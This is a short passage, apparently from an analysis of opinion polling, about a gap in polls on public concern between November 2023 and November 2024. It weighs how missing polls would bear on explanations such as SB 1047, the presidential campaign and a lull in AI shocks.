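The most serious gap in the polling is the year between November 2023 and late November 2024, when nearly all of the decline in concern occurred. If an unpublished poll from January 2024 had already found concern at 37 percent, neither SB 1047 nor the presidential campaign could have caused the decline. If concern was still at 43 percent in July 2024, the lull in AI shocks would look less important, and the final votes on the bill and the last months of the campaign would become the leading candidate explanations.
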